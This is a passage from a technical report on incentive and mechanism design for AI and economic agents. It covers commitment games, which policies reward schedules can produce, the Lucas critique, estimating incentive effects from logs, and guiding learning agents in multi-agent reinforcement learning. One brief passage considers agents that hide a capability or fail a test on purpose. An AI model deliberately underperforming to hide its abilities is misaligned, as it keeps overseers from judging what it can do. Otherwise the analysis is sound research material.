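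The job guarantee is fragile too. If a proportion *p* of workers are hard-working, with *p* between 1/3 and 1, the partly sorted equilibrium still exists, and the chance of a job in it is 1 − 0.3(1 − *p*). If 90% of workers are hard-working, that chance is 0.97, so the guarantee fails with even a few lazy workers. A designer might do better to require at least a 95% chance in every equilibrium, which means *p* must be at least 5/6.

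Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that governments can rarely change people's temperaments but can tax and reward them. The university tax of 5 would pass both tests if everybody knew about it. In every equilibrium, nobody goes to university, the firm hires everyone, and the worker gets 5.

A smaller tax can be much worse. With a tax of 3.5, perfect sorting becomes an equilibrium. Hard-working people go to university, find jobs and keep 0.5 after the tax, while lazy people don't go and get 0. The firm hires only graduates, and the worker's average payoff is 0.25. The equilibrium in which nobody goes to university still exists, and the tax makes no difference there, so a designer who checked only that equilibrium would conclude that the tax was harmless.

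### Checking the insurance forecasts

The insurance model from the previous part of the report also has several outcomes to choose between. Hammond and colleagues treat the ban on charging new and existing customers different prices as a pre-policy intervention, because insurers know about it before they set up their pricing algorithms.

A contract costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer. 72% of customers are willing to switch and 28% never do. Before the ban, the price is £206 for new customers and £244 for existing ones, and the £38 difference equals the cost of switching.

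The regulator expected the ban to reduce switching, raise prices for people who switch, lower them for people who renew, and leave customers better off on average. In the model, the average share of customers who switch falls from 36% to 21.6% and prices for them rise, as the regulator expected, but renewal prices also rise and customers are worse off.

At the forecast prices of £288 for the larger firm and £250 for its rival, one of the firms could gain by changing its price. The larger firm's customers who are willing to switch are indifferent between staying and leaving at these prices. If they stay, the rival can attract them by charging £249, which gives it 83.2% of the market at a profit of £43 per customer instead of 40% at £44. If they leave, the larger firm can keep them by charging £287, which gives it 60% of the market at £81 per customer instead of 16.8% at £82. No pair of fixed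 prices is an equilibrium of the model as described, so the firms would have to randomise.

The forecast of £224 for a ban combined with free switching has the same flaw, because at least one firm would gain by charging £223. The 36% figure for switching before the ban is also doubtful. It averages four outcomes, which differ in whether each firm's indifferent customers leave. A firm losing these customers at £244 could keep them by charging £243, so only the outcome with no switching is an equilibrium. The model therefore gives no reason to expect switching to fall.

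Chan and colleagues found that, in practice, departures rose among newer customers and fell among long-standing ones, as the regulator had expected. The regulator had forecast that customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance. The evaluation's central estimate for motor insurance was about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion. It gave no estimate for home insurance, the market in the model.

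### Committing to a policy in advance

Designers can also change a game by letting one agent, the leader, commit to a policy before another agent, the follower, chooses. Mishra and colleagues use this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays T because it is better whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3.

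The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If the leader plays T with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from L and 2(1 − *p*) from R, so the follower prefers R when *p* is below 2/3. The leader then gets 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*, which rises with *p* until the follower switches to L.

| Leader's commitment | Follower plays | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
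| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T with probability 1/2 | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T with probability 2/3 | R, if ties go the leader's way | 3⅔ | ⅔ |
| B, without the follower's knowledge | L | 1 | 0 |

Committing to B makes both agents better off than no commitment, but the leader's best commitment, playing T with probability 2/3, leaves the follower worse off. It is also risky for the leader, because the follower is then indifferent between L and R, and the leader would get only 1⅔ if the follower chose L. Committing to T with probability 0.65 makes R strictly better for the follower and still earns the leader 3.65.

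The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs. Garrido-Merchán analyses the same game except that the follower gets 1 instead of 2 when the leader plays B and the follower plays R. The follower then switches at 1/2, so a leader who committed to 2/3 by mistake would get 1⅔ instead of a possible 3.5. (He writes that a leader who can't randomise gains nothing from commitment, but committing to B yields 3 in his version too.)

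The last row of the table shows why the follower has to know about the leader's commitment. (Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff here as 2, but the leader gets 1 when playing B against L.) The follower also has to believe the commitment, and a promise alone may not be convincing, because once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play T and get 4. For AI systems, Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights and a reward model that nobody can alter as ways to make a commitment credible.

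In a causal game, commitment fixes the leader's decision rule. But the arrow from that rule to the follower's decision rule has to stay, because the leader benefits from committing only if the follower responds. If the follower played L regardless of the leader's policy, the leader could get at most 2.

### Which policies a reward schedule can produce

A reward schedule is a commitment too, since the designer promises a payment for each action and the agent responds. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) determine which deterministic policies a designer can get a single agent to follow when the payments can depend on the agent's action but not on the circumstances.

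Suppose a designer wants a robot to move quickly when an aisle is clear and slowly when it is crowded. The robot can see the aisle, but the designer observes only the robot's speed. If moving quickly is worth 3 more to the robot than moving slowly in a clear aisle, and 1 more in a crowded one, a bonus of 2 for moving slowly works. If the two values are swapped, no bonus works, because it would have to be at most 1 to keep the robot moving quickly in a clear aisle and at least 3 to slow it down in a crowded one.

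The general test considers cycles of signals, where a signal is what the agent learns before acting. Let U(*a*, *s*) be the agent's expected utility from action *a* after signal *s*, before any payment, and let *a*ₖ be the action the designer wants after signal *s*ₖ. Suitable payments exist if and only if every cycle of signals *s*₁, …, *s*_K, with *s*_K followed by *s*₁ again, satisfies

Σₖ [U(*a*ₖ, *s*ₖ) − U(*a*ₖ₊₁, *s*ₖ)] ≥ 0.

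This means the agent can't gain in total by taking, after each signal, the action meant for the next signal in the cycle. Payments cancel out around the cycle, so they don't appear in the condition. In the robot example, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2 with the first set of values and 1 − 3 = −2 with the second.

Private preferences create a similar problem. Suppose hasty robots gain 3 by moving quickly, careful robots gain 1, and only the robot itself knows which kind it is. The designer can get hasty robots to move quickly and careful ones to move slowly by paying 2 for moving slowly. The reverse is impossible, because any payment large enough to slow down the hasty robots would slow down the careful ones too. A designer who knew each robot's preferences could achieve it by paying only the hasty ones to move slowly.

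The designer can ask the agent to report its preferences and let the report determine the reward schedule. A dishonest agent can then choose the schedule meant for another type and make the best use of it, perhaps by acting in a way that the other type never would. Let G_t(*t′*) be the expected utility that an agent of type *t* gets from the schedule meant for type *t′* when it does this, before any fixed payment for the report itself. The designer needs schedules that pass the signal test for every type, and for which every cycle of types also satisfies

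Σₖ [G_tₖ(*t*ₖ) − G_tₖ(*t*ₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

| | Designer knows the agent's preferences | Preferences are private |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns nothing new before acting | Any policy the agent is able to carry out | Policies that pass the test for types |
| Agent learns something new before acting | Policies that pass the test for signals | Policies that pass both tests together |

The test for types applies only to lies the agent can tell without being caught. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. If careful robots can pass a test that hasty ones can't, a hasty robot can't pose as a careful one. The designer can then require robots that pass the test to move quickly and the rest to move slowly, and pay both the same. A careful robot gains 1 by revealing its ability, so it has no reason to fail on purpose.

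With finitely many types, signals and actions, the designer can use a linear program to check in polynomial time whether rewards can produce a particular policy. Finding the best policy is harder because the designer has to search through many candidates. The result also assumes that the designer keeps every promise, can set payments of any size and can forbid actions outright. It guarantees that honest reporting and the desired actions are among the agent's best choices, but other choices may be equally good for the agent.

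In a game, the utilities in these tests also depend on what the other agents do. Suppose a second robot starts using the aisles, which lowers the value of moving quickly in a clear aisle from 3 to 1.5. The bonus of 2 would then make the first robot move slowly everywhere. To rely on a reward schedule, the designer has to either repeat the tests for every policy the other agents might adopt or change the game so that those policies don't affect what the agent gains from each action.

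## Estimating the effect of an incentive from logged behaviour

The tests for reward schedules assume that the designer knows the agent's utilities, but often the designer has only a log of what agents did under earlier incentives. The agents chose their decision rules in response to those incentives, and may choose different ones under a new incentive.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations in large economic models reflect people's best decision rules. Those rules depend on how people expect the government to behave, so the equations change when the government changes its behaviour. A model may therefore forecast the next few months well and still be wrong about what a new tax or spending rule would do.

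*Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) gives the classic example of the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship between inflation and unemployment that forecasters took for a trade-off the government could exploit. In Lucas's version, firms produce more when prices are higher than they expected, because they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and each percentage point above that raises output by 0.5%. Records from these years will show higher output whenever inflation reaches 3%. But if the government aims for 3% every year, firms will come to expect it and output will return to normal.

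Lucas also analysed a tax credit for investment. Hall and Jorgenson had earlier treated the credit as permanent, so that it simply made equipment cheaper. But firms that expect the credit to end have another reason to buy now, because equipment will cost more later. Lucas assumed a 14% cost of capital, 15% annual depreciation, and a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching this credit on would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implies. The ratio is about 7 for a credit that comes often but never lasts.

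His remedy was to estimate how behaviour varies with the government's rule. The forecaster needs the function θ(λ), where θ stands for the numbers that describe behaviour and λ for those that describe the rule. Ordinary models use the single value of θ that held in the past. He thought past data might reveal this function for rules that people had heard about and understood, but he saw no way to forecast responses to a series of unannounced decisions.

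Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts two earlier papers. Rudebusch (2005) found that the critique had only modest importance for monetary models, while Lindé (2001) argued that the usual statistical test can't detect its effect in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats a common defence of the old estimates, that the public may take a long time to notice a small policy change. This defence is weak when the designer announces the change, and even weaker when the agent is a program that reads the new terms before every decision.

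### Announcing a function

*Single-Stage Causal Incentive Design via Optimal Interventions* (Bejos, Morales and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how one agent responds to different incentives. In its method, causal incentive design, one agent, the principal, announces an incentive function γ, which specifies the action it will take in response to each possible action by the other agent, the follower. The follower then chooses an action M, the principal takes the action L that γ prescribes, perhaps with some error, and both receive their payoffs. Neither knows the other's utility function. For example, a bank announces an interest rate, a business decides how much to borrow, and the bank collects interest on the loan.

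Game theorists call this an inverse Stackelberg game. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader announces a constant function, so its action doesn't depend on what the follower does. The leader can do better with a function that varies with the follower's move. In the earlier commitment example, the leader's best commitment to a random choice between T and B gave it an expected payoff of 3⅔. Suppose the leader instead moves second, and announces that it will answer L with B, and R with T 95% of the time and B the other 5%. The follower expects 0 from L and 0.1 from R, so it plays R, and the leader's expected payoff is 3.95.

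Finding the best function can be hard even for a principal who knows everyone's utilities. Bejos and colleagues relate the task to bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. Bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard even when both objectives are linear, but this result is about large problems with many constraints. If each side has a short list of actions and the principal may announce any function, the principal can check each pair of actions. For each pair, it promises the intended response to the action it wants and the harshest response to every other action, then checks whether the follower would still prefer a different action.

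The causal graph has arrows from γ to M and L, from M to L, and from both M and L to each side's payoff. In a mechanised graph, γ would be the principal's decision rule, with an arrow to the follower's decision rule. Bejos and colleagues leave out the follower's decision rule and draw its effect as an arrow directly from γ to M. A forecast that treats behaviour as fixed omits this arrow.

If Y is the principal's payoff, the quantity to estimate is

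V(γ) = E[Y | do(γ)],

the principal's expected payoff when it imposes γ. The follower knows γ before choosing, so this is a pre-policy intervention.

### From the log to an expected payoff

Each record in the log contains an incentive function, the follower's action, the principal's action and the principal's payoff. The probability of a record is

p(γ) × p(m | γ) × p(l | m, γ) × p(y | l, m, γ).

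The g-formula is the rule used earlier for the sprinkler. Here it deletes the first factor, because the principal now chooses γ, and keeps the rest. Averaging the payoff over what remains gives

V(γ) = ∫ [ ∫ E(Y | l, m, γ) p(l | m, γ) dl ] p(m | γ) dm.

The inner average, in square brackets, is over errors in the principal's own action, such as interest that arrives late or only in part, with the follower's action held fixed. The outer average is over what followers do when they face γ.

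No arrows lead into γ, so V(γ) also equals the average payoff in records where the principal used γ. A bank with thousands of loans on the terms it is considering could simply average their profits. The two layers help when the log contains few or no such records. The principal can work out what γ prescribes for any follower action, so it only has to learn from other records how the follower responds and how payoffs depend on the two actions.

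To calculate the inner average, Bejos and colleagues assume that L equals γ(M) plus normally distributed noise. They use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which takes a weighted sum of the payoffs at a few chosen values of the noise. The noise cancels out if the payoff is linear in L, but otherwise its size affects the average. For example, suppose the bank's payoff also includes a penalty of 0.01 times the square of its collections, which average 9 with a standard deviation of 5. The average penalty is 0.01 × (81 + 25) = 1.06, but ignoring the noise would give 0.81.

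The outer average weights each record by how closely its incentive function resembles the proposed one. If dᵢ is the distance between the two functions, record i gets a weight proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2h²), and the weights sum to 1. The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The estimate of V(γ) is the weighted average of the inner results over the follower actions in the log.

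### A bank chooses an interest rate

Bejos and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank that announces an interest rate α and a fixed fee β. A business that borrows M owes αM + β. The bank's profit is b + rL + qM plus noise, where L is what it collects, b is a fixed amount, r is the value of each unit collected, and q is usually negative because lending has costs. Writing M(α, β) for average borrowing under given terms, the expected profit is

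V = b + rβ + (rα + q) M(α, β).

The paper gives no figures, so the numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Let b = 0, r = 1, q = −0.05 and β = 0, and let average borrowing be 100 − 400α.

| Interest rate | Borrowing | Profit | Profit forecast if borrowing stayed at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Profit peaks at a rate of 0.15. A bank that charged 0.10 in the past and treated borrowing as fixed would expect profit to keep rising with the rate. It would therefore choose 0.25, the highest rate in the table, and have no borrowers.

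To estimate V from a log, the bank fits two regressions, both giving more weight to loans on similar terms. One relates profit to collections and loan size, which gives b, r and q. The other relates loan size to the rate and fee, which gives M(α, β).

Both regressions need loans on varied terms. If every loan had an interest rate of 0.10 and every borrower paid exactly what they owed, profit would always be 0.05 times the loan. The true values r = 1 and q = −0.05 fit this, but so do r = 0.5 and q = 0, and the second pair would give a profit of 3 instead of 4 at an interest rate of 0.15.

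The forecast also depends on how the bank uses nearby loans. Suppose the log has rates of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, with average loans of 68, 60 and 52, and the bank wants to forecast its profit at 0.15. A weighted average of these loans can't be below 52, so the general method from the previous part would forecast a profit of at least 5.2. The regression in the loan example fits a slope, and correctly predicts a loan of 40 and a profit of 4. This works only because borrowing keeps falling at the same pace beyond 0.12. If a rival lender offered 0.13, all the borrowers might leave before the bank's rate reached 0.15, and the bank couldn't learn this from the log.

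### Searching over functions

With only a rate and a fee to set, the bank could try every combination on a grid. For richer families of functions, Bejos and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts V for functions that the search hasn't tried yet, and says how uncertain each prediction is. At step t, the search picks the function with the highest value of

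predicted V(γ) + √κₜ × standard deviation of the prediction.

It then estimates V for that function from the log and updates the model. With 100 candidate functions and a 5% tolerance for error, √κₜ starts at about 4. Suppose the model predicts a profit of 3.9 at a rate of 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3.4 at 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores are 4.3 and 5.4, so the search tries 0.18 next, even though 0.14 has the higher predicted profit. The whole search runs on a computer before the bank makes any offer.

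The regret after T steps is the total amount by which the functions tried fall short of the best one, γ*:

R_T = Σₜ [V(γ*) − V(γₜ)].

For a finite set of functions, Bejos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ √(C T κ_T I_T).

Here δ is the tolerance for error and C is a constant that depends on the noise. The information gain, I_T, measures how much T evaluations reduce uncertainty about V. If κ_T I_T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per step tends to zero, and the best function tried is at least as good as the average one. Progress may be slow, however. If C κ_T I_T stayed at 100, the bound on the average shortfall would be 1 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. For infinite sets of functions, the bound has an extra term for approximating the set by a finite one.

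Bejos and colleagues present these bounds as a guarantee about the incentive that the principal finally deploys. The proof assumes that each estimate's error averages zero, given everything the search has seen so far. This is unlikely to hold when every estimate comes from the same fixed log, because estimating V twice for the same function gives the same error twice. If the log makes high interest rates look too profitable, a longer search will only get closer to the wrong rate.

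They report no simulations and leave case studies to later work, so nobody has yet shown how accurate the whole method is.

### Hidden common causes

The g-formula is valid only if nothing outside the graph affects both the logged incentive and what followed. Suppose the bank charges 0.15 in booms and 0.10 in slumps, and borrowing is 120 − 400α in a boom and 80 − 400α in a slump. If booms and slumps are equally common, average borrowing at a given rate is 100 − 400α, as before. But in the log, loans average 60 at 0.15 and 40 at 0.10, so borrowing seems to rise with the rate. Extending this trend to a rate of 0.20 predicts loans of 80 and a profit of 12. At that rate, the bank would actually lend 20 on average and make a profit of 3.

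If the log records the state of the economy, the bank can estimate the response to the rate separately in booms and slumps and then average the two. It can do this only if it sometimes charged different rates in the same conditions, which it never did in this log.

A small experiment avoids the problem. If the bank offers 0.10 or 0.12 at random, the economy can't explain a systematic difference between the two groups. The groups would borrow 60 and 52 on average, so the bank can calculate that raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.11 would add about 0.4 to profit. *A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) shows that one such test, combined with knowledge of how the agent values money, is enough to find the best small adjustment to an existing contract. The test doesn't show how far the principal should go in that direction.

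Hidden causes can also link the follower's action to the principal's payoff. Businesses that expect to default may care less about the interest rate, so those that still borrow at a high rate may be riskier. If this changes q from −0.05 to −0.08 at a rate of 0.15, profit at that rate is 0.07 × 40 = 2.8, and the bank would earn more by staying at 0.10. The bank would find this out from loans made at rates near 0.15, but not by applying the value of q from its existing loans.

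*Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much can depend on such causes. It extends the earlier prisoner's dilemma with instincts to repeated play. If both prisoners always stay silent, each gets −1 per round, whether their instincts are good or bad. If they follow their instincts, each gets 0 per round when the instincts are good and −2.4 when they are bad. An incentive that kept them silent would therefore leave each prisoner worse off by 1 per round in the first case and better off by about 1.4 in the second. A designer who only tested dictated actions would see identical results in both cases, so the designer also needs a log of what the prisoners do when left alone.

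### Overlap between old and new incentives

The log also needs enough records with incentives similar to the proposed one, a condition that statisticians call overlap or positivity. Bejos and colleagues measure it with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For three records with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective sample size is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. Equal weights would give 3, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 1.04, because one record would determine almost the whole estimate. They suggest searching only functions for which the effective sample size is above a chosen minimum and no weight exceeds a chosen maximum.

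These two checks can miss a complete lack of overlap. Suppose the log has 1,000 loans, all at 0.10, and the bank is considering 0.25. Every loan is equally far from the proposal, so every weight is 0.001 and the effective sample size is 1,000. The estimate passes both checks even though the log contains no information about how borrowers respond to a higher rate, because making the weights sum to 1 removes the information about distance. The bank should therefore also limit how far the proposed function may be from the logged ones.

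A wide bandwidth causes a milder form of the same problem, because it raises the effective sample size by counting records that are less similar. Bejos and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with several bandwidths and distrusting it if it changes much.

### A follower that has changed

Even a varied log with no hidden causes shows only how the follower behaved when the log was recorded. Suppose the borrower is a purchasing agent built on a language model, and its developer has since retrained it to compare lenders. Borrowing is now 100 − 600α. At the old best rate of 0.15, the business borrows 10 and the bank makes 1. The best rate is now about 0.108, at which the bank makes about 2.04.

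Before changing its terms, the bank can check whether retraining has changed how the agent responds to rates. At the current rate of 0.10, the response function from the old log gives loans of 60, but the retrained agent borrows 40. A gap like this in recent records shows that the old function no longer holds. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that it still holds, because retraining may have changed only how the agent responds to rates it hasn't faced yet.

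What the log shows also depends on what the follower knew. If earlier borrowers learned the true rate only after signing, their behaviour shows how they respond to a secret change. If the low rates in the log came from one-week promotions, businesses may have brought forward loans they would have taken anyway. As with the tax credit, the bank can't use these records to predict the effect of a permanent change. The model has a single stage, so it leaves out this timing.

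### More than one follower

Causal incentive design is worked out for one principal and one follower. Bejos and colleagues sketch two extensions. In one, there are several followers, each with its own incentive function and a payoff that doesn't depend on what the others do. The principal can then estimate each follower's response separately and combine the results.

If one function applies to everybody and the followers affect each other, the principal needs the probability of each combination of actions, p(m₁, m₂ | γ). The same incentive may have several equilibria. Bejos and colleagues suggest assuming there is only one, learning from data which one the followers select, or assigning probabilities to them. None of these is easy with a log from a single equilibrium. In the job market, for example, a designer who only has records from the equilibrium where nobody goes to university can't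 use them to predict what would happen if workers started going. The log also has to cover combinations of actions, which takes far more data than covering each follower's actions separately.

### Inferring what agents want

Another approach is to infer the agents' preferences from the log and then solve the new game. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) argues for this using learned models of an economy. The modeller can substitute a new government rule if the model has learned people's preferences and the available technology separately from the old rule, but not if it has learned only their combined result. When people look ahead, the modeller also has to recalculate their decision rules.

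Kaynar and Siddiq (2022) apply this idea to online labour platforms. They use past contracts and their results to estimate how a worker's output depends on effort. A platform can then use this estimate to design performance pay.

*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) presents an earlier method for games with several agents. It uses a log of what agents did under old rules to predict what they would do under new ones. Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, and each values the item at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. In equilibrium, each bids half of their value, so a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. An analyst can use the recovered values to calculate revenue under another auction format, even if the log contains no auctions of that kind.

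This calculation assumes that the old bids were in equilibrium and the new ones will be, that only one set of values fits the log, that the new game has a single equilibrium, and that the analyst has the payoffs right. Peysakhovich and colleagues relax these assumptions by allowing each agent to fall short of its best payoff by up to ε, in both the old game and the new one. They then look for the highest and lowest outcomes consistent with the log.

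The range can be wide even when ε is small. In a second-price auction, bidding Δ too low costs a bidder only about Δ²/2, because it matters only when the rival's bid falls in the gap. An ε of 0.01 is just 3% of the winner's average gain of 1/3 in the original auction (the paper puts it at 4%), but it allows bidders to bid about 0.14 too low. If both do, revenue falls by roughly 0.14 from its normal level of 1/3, and misjudging the values in the original auction can lower the forecast by a similar amount again. A standard error wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only the uncertainty from limited data and is calculated as if the model were correct.

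Some logs don't show what people prefer, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Peysakhovich and colleagues consider three students who all value school A at 5, B at 4 and C at 0, under a system that fills as many first choices as possible. If all three rank A first, each has an expected value of 3. A student who ranks B first instead is certain to get 4. An analyst who sees a student rank B first therefore can't tell whether the student prefers B or prefers A but wants to avoid C. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a system in which ranking schools honestly is always the best strategy.

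Calculating the exact range is NP-hard, even for two-player games. Peysakhovich and colleagues therefore use an iterative method in which simulated agents repeatedly respond to each other's past choices. If the method converges, the result is consistent with the log, and changing any one agent's choice can't make it more extreme, though changing several agents' choices at once might.

Causal incentive design does not require a model of the follower's utility, but the log has to contain incentives like the proposed one. Inferring preferences can work with a log from a single set of rules, but only if the analyst has the right model of what agents want and how they choose. For a trained system that may not be maximising anything simple, finding the right model may be harder than finding a suitable log.

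*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) describes a way to forecast behaviour after a change without solving the new game. If the change produces circumstances that already occur in the log, the forecaster can use the behaviour seen there. For example, if a subsidy made a poor town as profitable for shops as a rich one, the forecaster could expect shops to open as they do in rich towns. This again requires overlap, and shops must respond to the subsidy as they would to local wealth.

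### Predictions that people can influence

A designer sometimes doesn't need to forecast the follower's response. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study a leader who commits to a formula for predicting an outcome, and a follower who then changes some of the formula's inputs to serve its own goals. The leader wants accurate predictions. It knows which inputs the follower can change, but may not know exactly what the follower wants.

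In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect how likely a claim is. A driver who adds safety features gets a lower premium and becomes less likely to claim. A driver who switches to a colour associated with fewer claims also gets a lower premium but is no safer, so the insurer's prediction is now wrong.

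If the insurer uses only the direct causes of claims, drivers can lower the prediction only by changing those causes. When the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the average squared error equals the variance of the noise, whatever drivers do. Kühne and colleagues prove that the leader (here, the insurer) can often do better by also using some effects of the outcome that the follower (here, the driver) can't manipulate. For two common types of follower objective, this larger set of inputs, called the stable blanket, never does worse than the causes alone.

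These guarantees concern accuracy, so a bank can't use them to find the most profitable interest rate. They also assume that the leader knows the correct formula for every input the follower might choose. If drivers install more safety features than any car in the insurer's records had, the insurer must extrapolate, just as the bank does when it considers a rate it has never charged.

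## Setting incentives for agents that are still learning

Agents in training keep changing how they respond to incentives, whereas a bank that estimates how borrowers respond to interest rates assumes that their way of responding is settled. Each agent updates its policy based on its rewards, which depend on what the other agents were doing at the time. A designer who sets an incentive during training therefore has to consider how the agents will learn as well as which policies they might end up with.

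### Why learners unsettle one another

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the well-rewarded actions. Developers often train each agent separately, as if the others were part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this assumption fails when all the agents learn at once.

Matching pennies shows what can happen. Let *p* be the probability that the player who wants the coins to match shows heads, and *q* the probability that the opponent does. The first player's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), and the opponent's is the negative of this. Suppose that at each update both players move their probability in the direction that raises their own payoff, with a step size η:

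*p* ← *p* + 2η(2*q* − 1),  *q* ← *q* − 2η(2*p* − 1).

The only equilibrium is *p* = *q* = 1/2. If training starts at *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5 with η = 0.05, the players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. After 32 updates they have completed one loop, and *p* is about 0.87. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it.

In the relevance graph for this game, each player's decision rule depends on the other's, which forms a cycle. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects such cycles with unstable training. When there is a cycle, agents that learn separately are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. A common remedy is centralised training, in which the algorithm uses information from all the agents, although each agent later acts on its own observations. Liu and colleagues compare this to solving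 a group of interdependent decision rules jointly.

Learning may fail when there is a cycle, but it doesn't always. The prisoner's dilemma has a cycle, yet agents that learn separately both drift towards defecting, because defecting is always better for each of them. Learning can also fail without a cycle, for other reasons. In the warehouse, for example, robot two can learn when to patrol without knowing robot one's policy, but only if robot one keeps trying both speeds.

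### Guiding one agent

Liu and colleagues propose giving an extra goal to one member of a team and letting the others adapt. They illustrate this with two companies that share a warehouse. Each can organise its stock to save space or to move items quickly, with these payoffs (company A's first):

| | B saves space | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A goes for speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

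In one equilibrium both companies save space, and in another both go for speed. Separate learners can easily end up in the second, which is worse, because speed gives a company a higher payoff whenever the other saves space less than 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't give a size for the incentive, but any bonus above 2 for company A when it saves space would work. Company A would then prefer to save space whatever B does, and B's best response would be to save space too, without being paid or told to.

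In their general method, the designer adds a new parent to the chosen agent's decision. This parent is the output of a guidance module, a small neural network that takes in the agent's observations and a measure of progress towards the extra goal. If *U* is the sum of the team's reward and the extra reward, and *u*\* is its desired value, the designer wants guidance that maximises

Pr(*U* = *u*\* | do(guidance)) − Pr(*U* = *u*\*).

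Liu and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a best form of guidance exists and does no harm. It does no harm because the options include giving no guidance at all. The proof doesn't show that training will find the best guidance.

They draw the guided game without a cycle between the agents' rules, but in their experiments the guided agent still receives the team's reward. That reward depends on what its teammates do, so the reachability test would keep the arrow from the teammates' rules to the guided agent's. As with the bonus of 2, any independence holds only for the actual payoffs, and only if the extra reward is large enough to determine what the guided agent does.

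Liu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the navigation task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The experimenters rewarded one agent for staying close to a particular landmark, either a fixed one or the one farthest from its teammates. The other task was the card game Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The team scores by playing the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. The experimenters trained one player to follow a convention. One such convention gives priority to hints about 5s, because each colour has only one 5 and a teammate might discard it by mistake.

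They ran each test with five random seeds and reported the results as plotted curves, which show these patterns:

| Comparison | Team's task | Extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding one agent, compared with no guidance | Usually better | Better |
| Guiding one agent, compared with guiding all of them (Hanabi) | About the same | Better for each guided agent |
| Extra reward with the guidance module, compared with extra reward alone | Better | About the same |

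With guidance, agents that learned separately did about as well as agents with centralised training. This fits the prediction that breaking a cycle helps separate learners. But guidance also gives the agent an extra reward, an extra network and an extra input, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of breaking the cycle. Liu and colleagues suggest that guiding every agent did worse on the extra goal because it is hard to give several agents goals that don't interfere with each other.

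The benefit was sensitive to noise that the agents had not encountered in training. The guided team kept its advantage when the experimenters disturbed the Hanabi players' beliefs about their cards throughout training and testing. When they added noise only in testing, at a tenth of that strength, the guided team scored about the same as an unguided team whose members shared one network. It also followed the convention no better than an unguided team with separate networks.

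The designer also has to choose which agent to guide. When one agent in the navigation task was five times as fast as the other two, guiding a slower agent worked slightly better. Liu and colleagues think this was because the two slower agents had the most trouble coordinating. The method assumes that the designer knows the causal graph and that the extra goal doesn't conflict with the team's. For example, a bonus for speed in the shared warehouse could lead both companies to the worse equilibrium.

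### Agents that learn what to pay

An agent can also learn for itself what to pay the others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a policy with parameters θ and a separate incentive function with parameters η. The incentive function sets a reward for each of the other agents, depending on their actions. Training repeats these steps:

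1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the game and from each other.
2. Each agent *j* updates its policy to increase its total reward: θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β × (estimated gradient of *j*'s total reward), where β is the learning rate.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent *i* adjusts ηᵢ to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

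Step 4 uses the chain rule. If Jᵢ is agent *i*'s game reward in the new episode, then

∇_ηᵢ Jᵢ = Σⱼ (∇_ηᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ.

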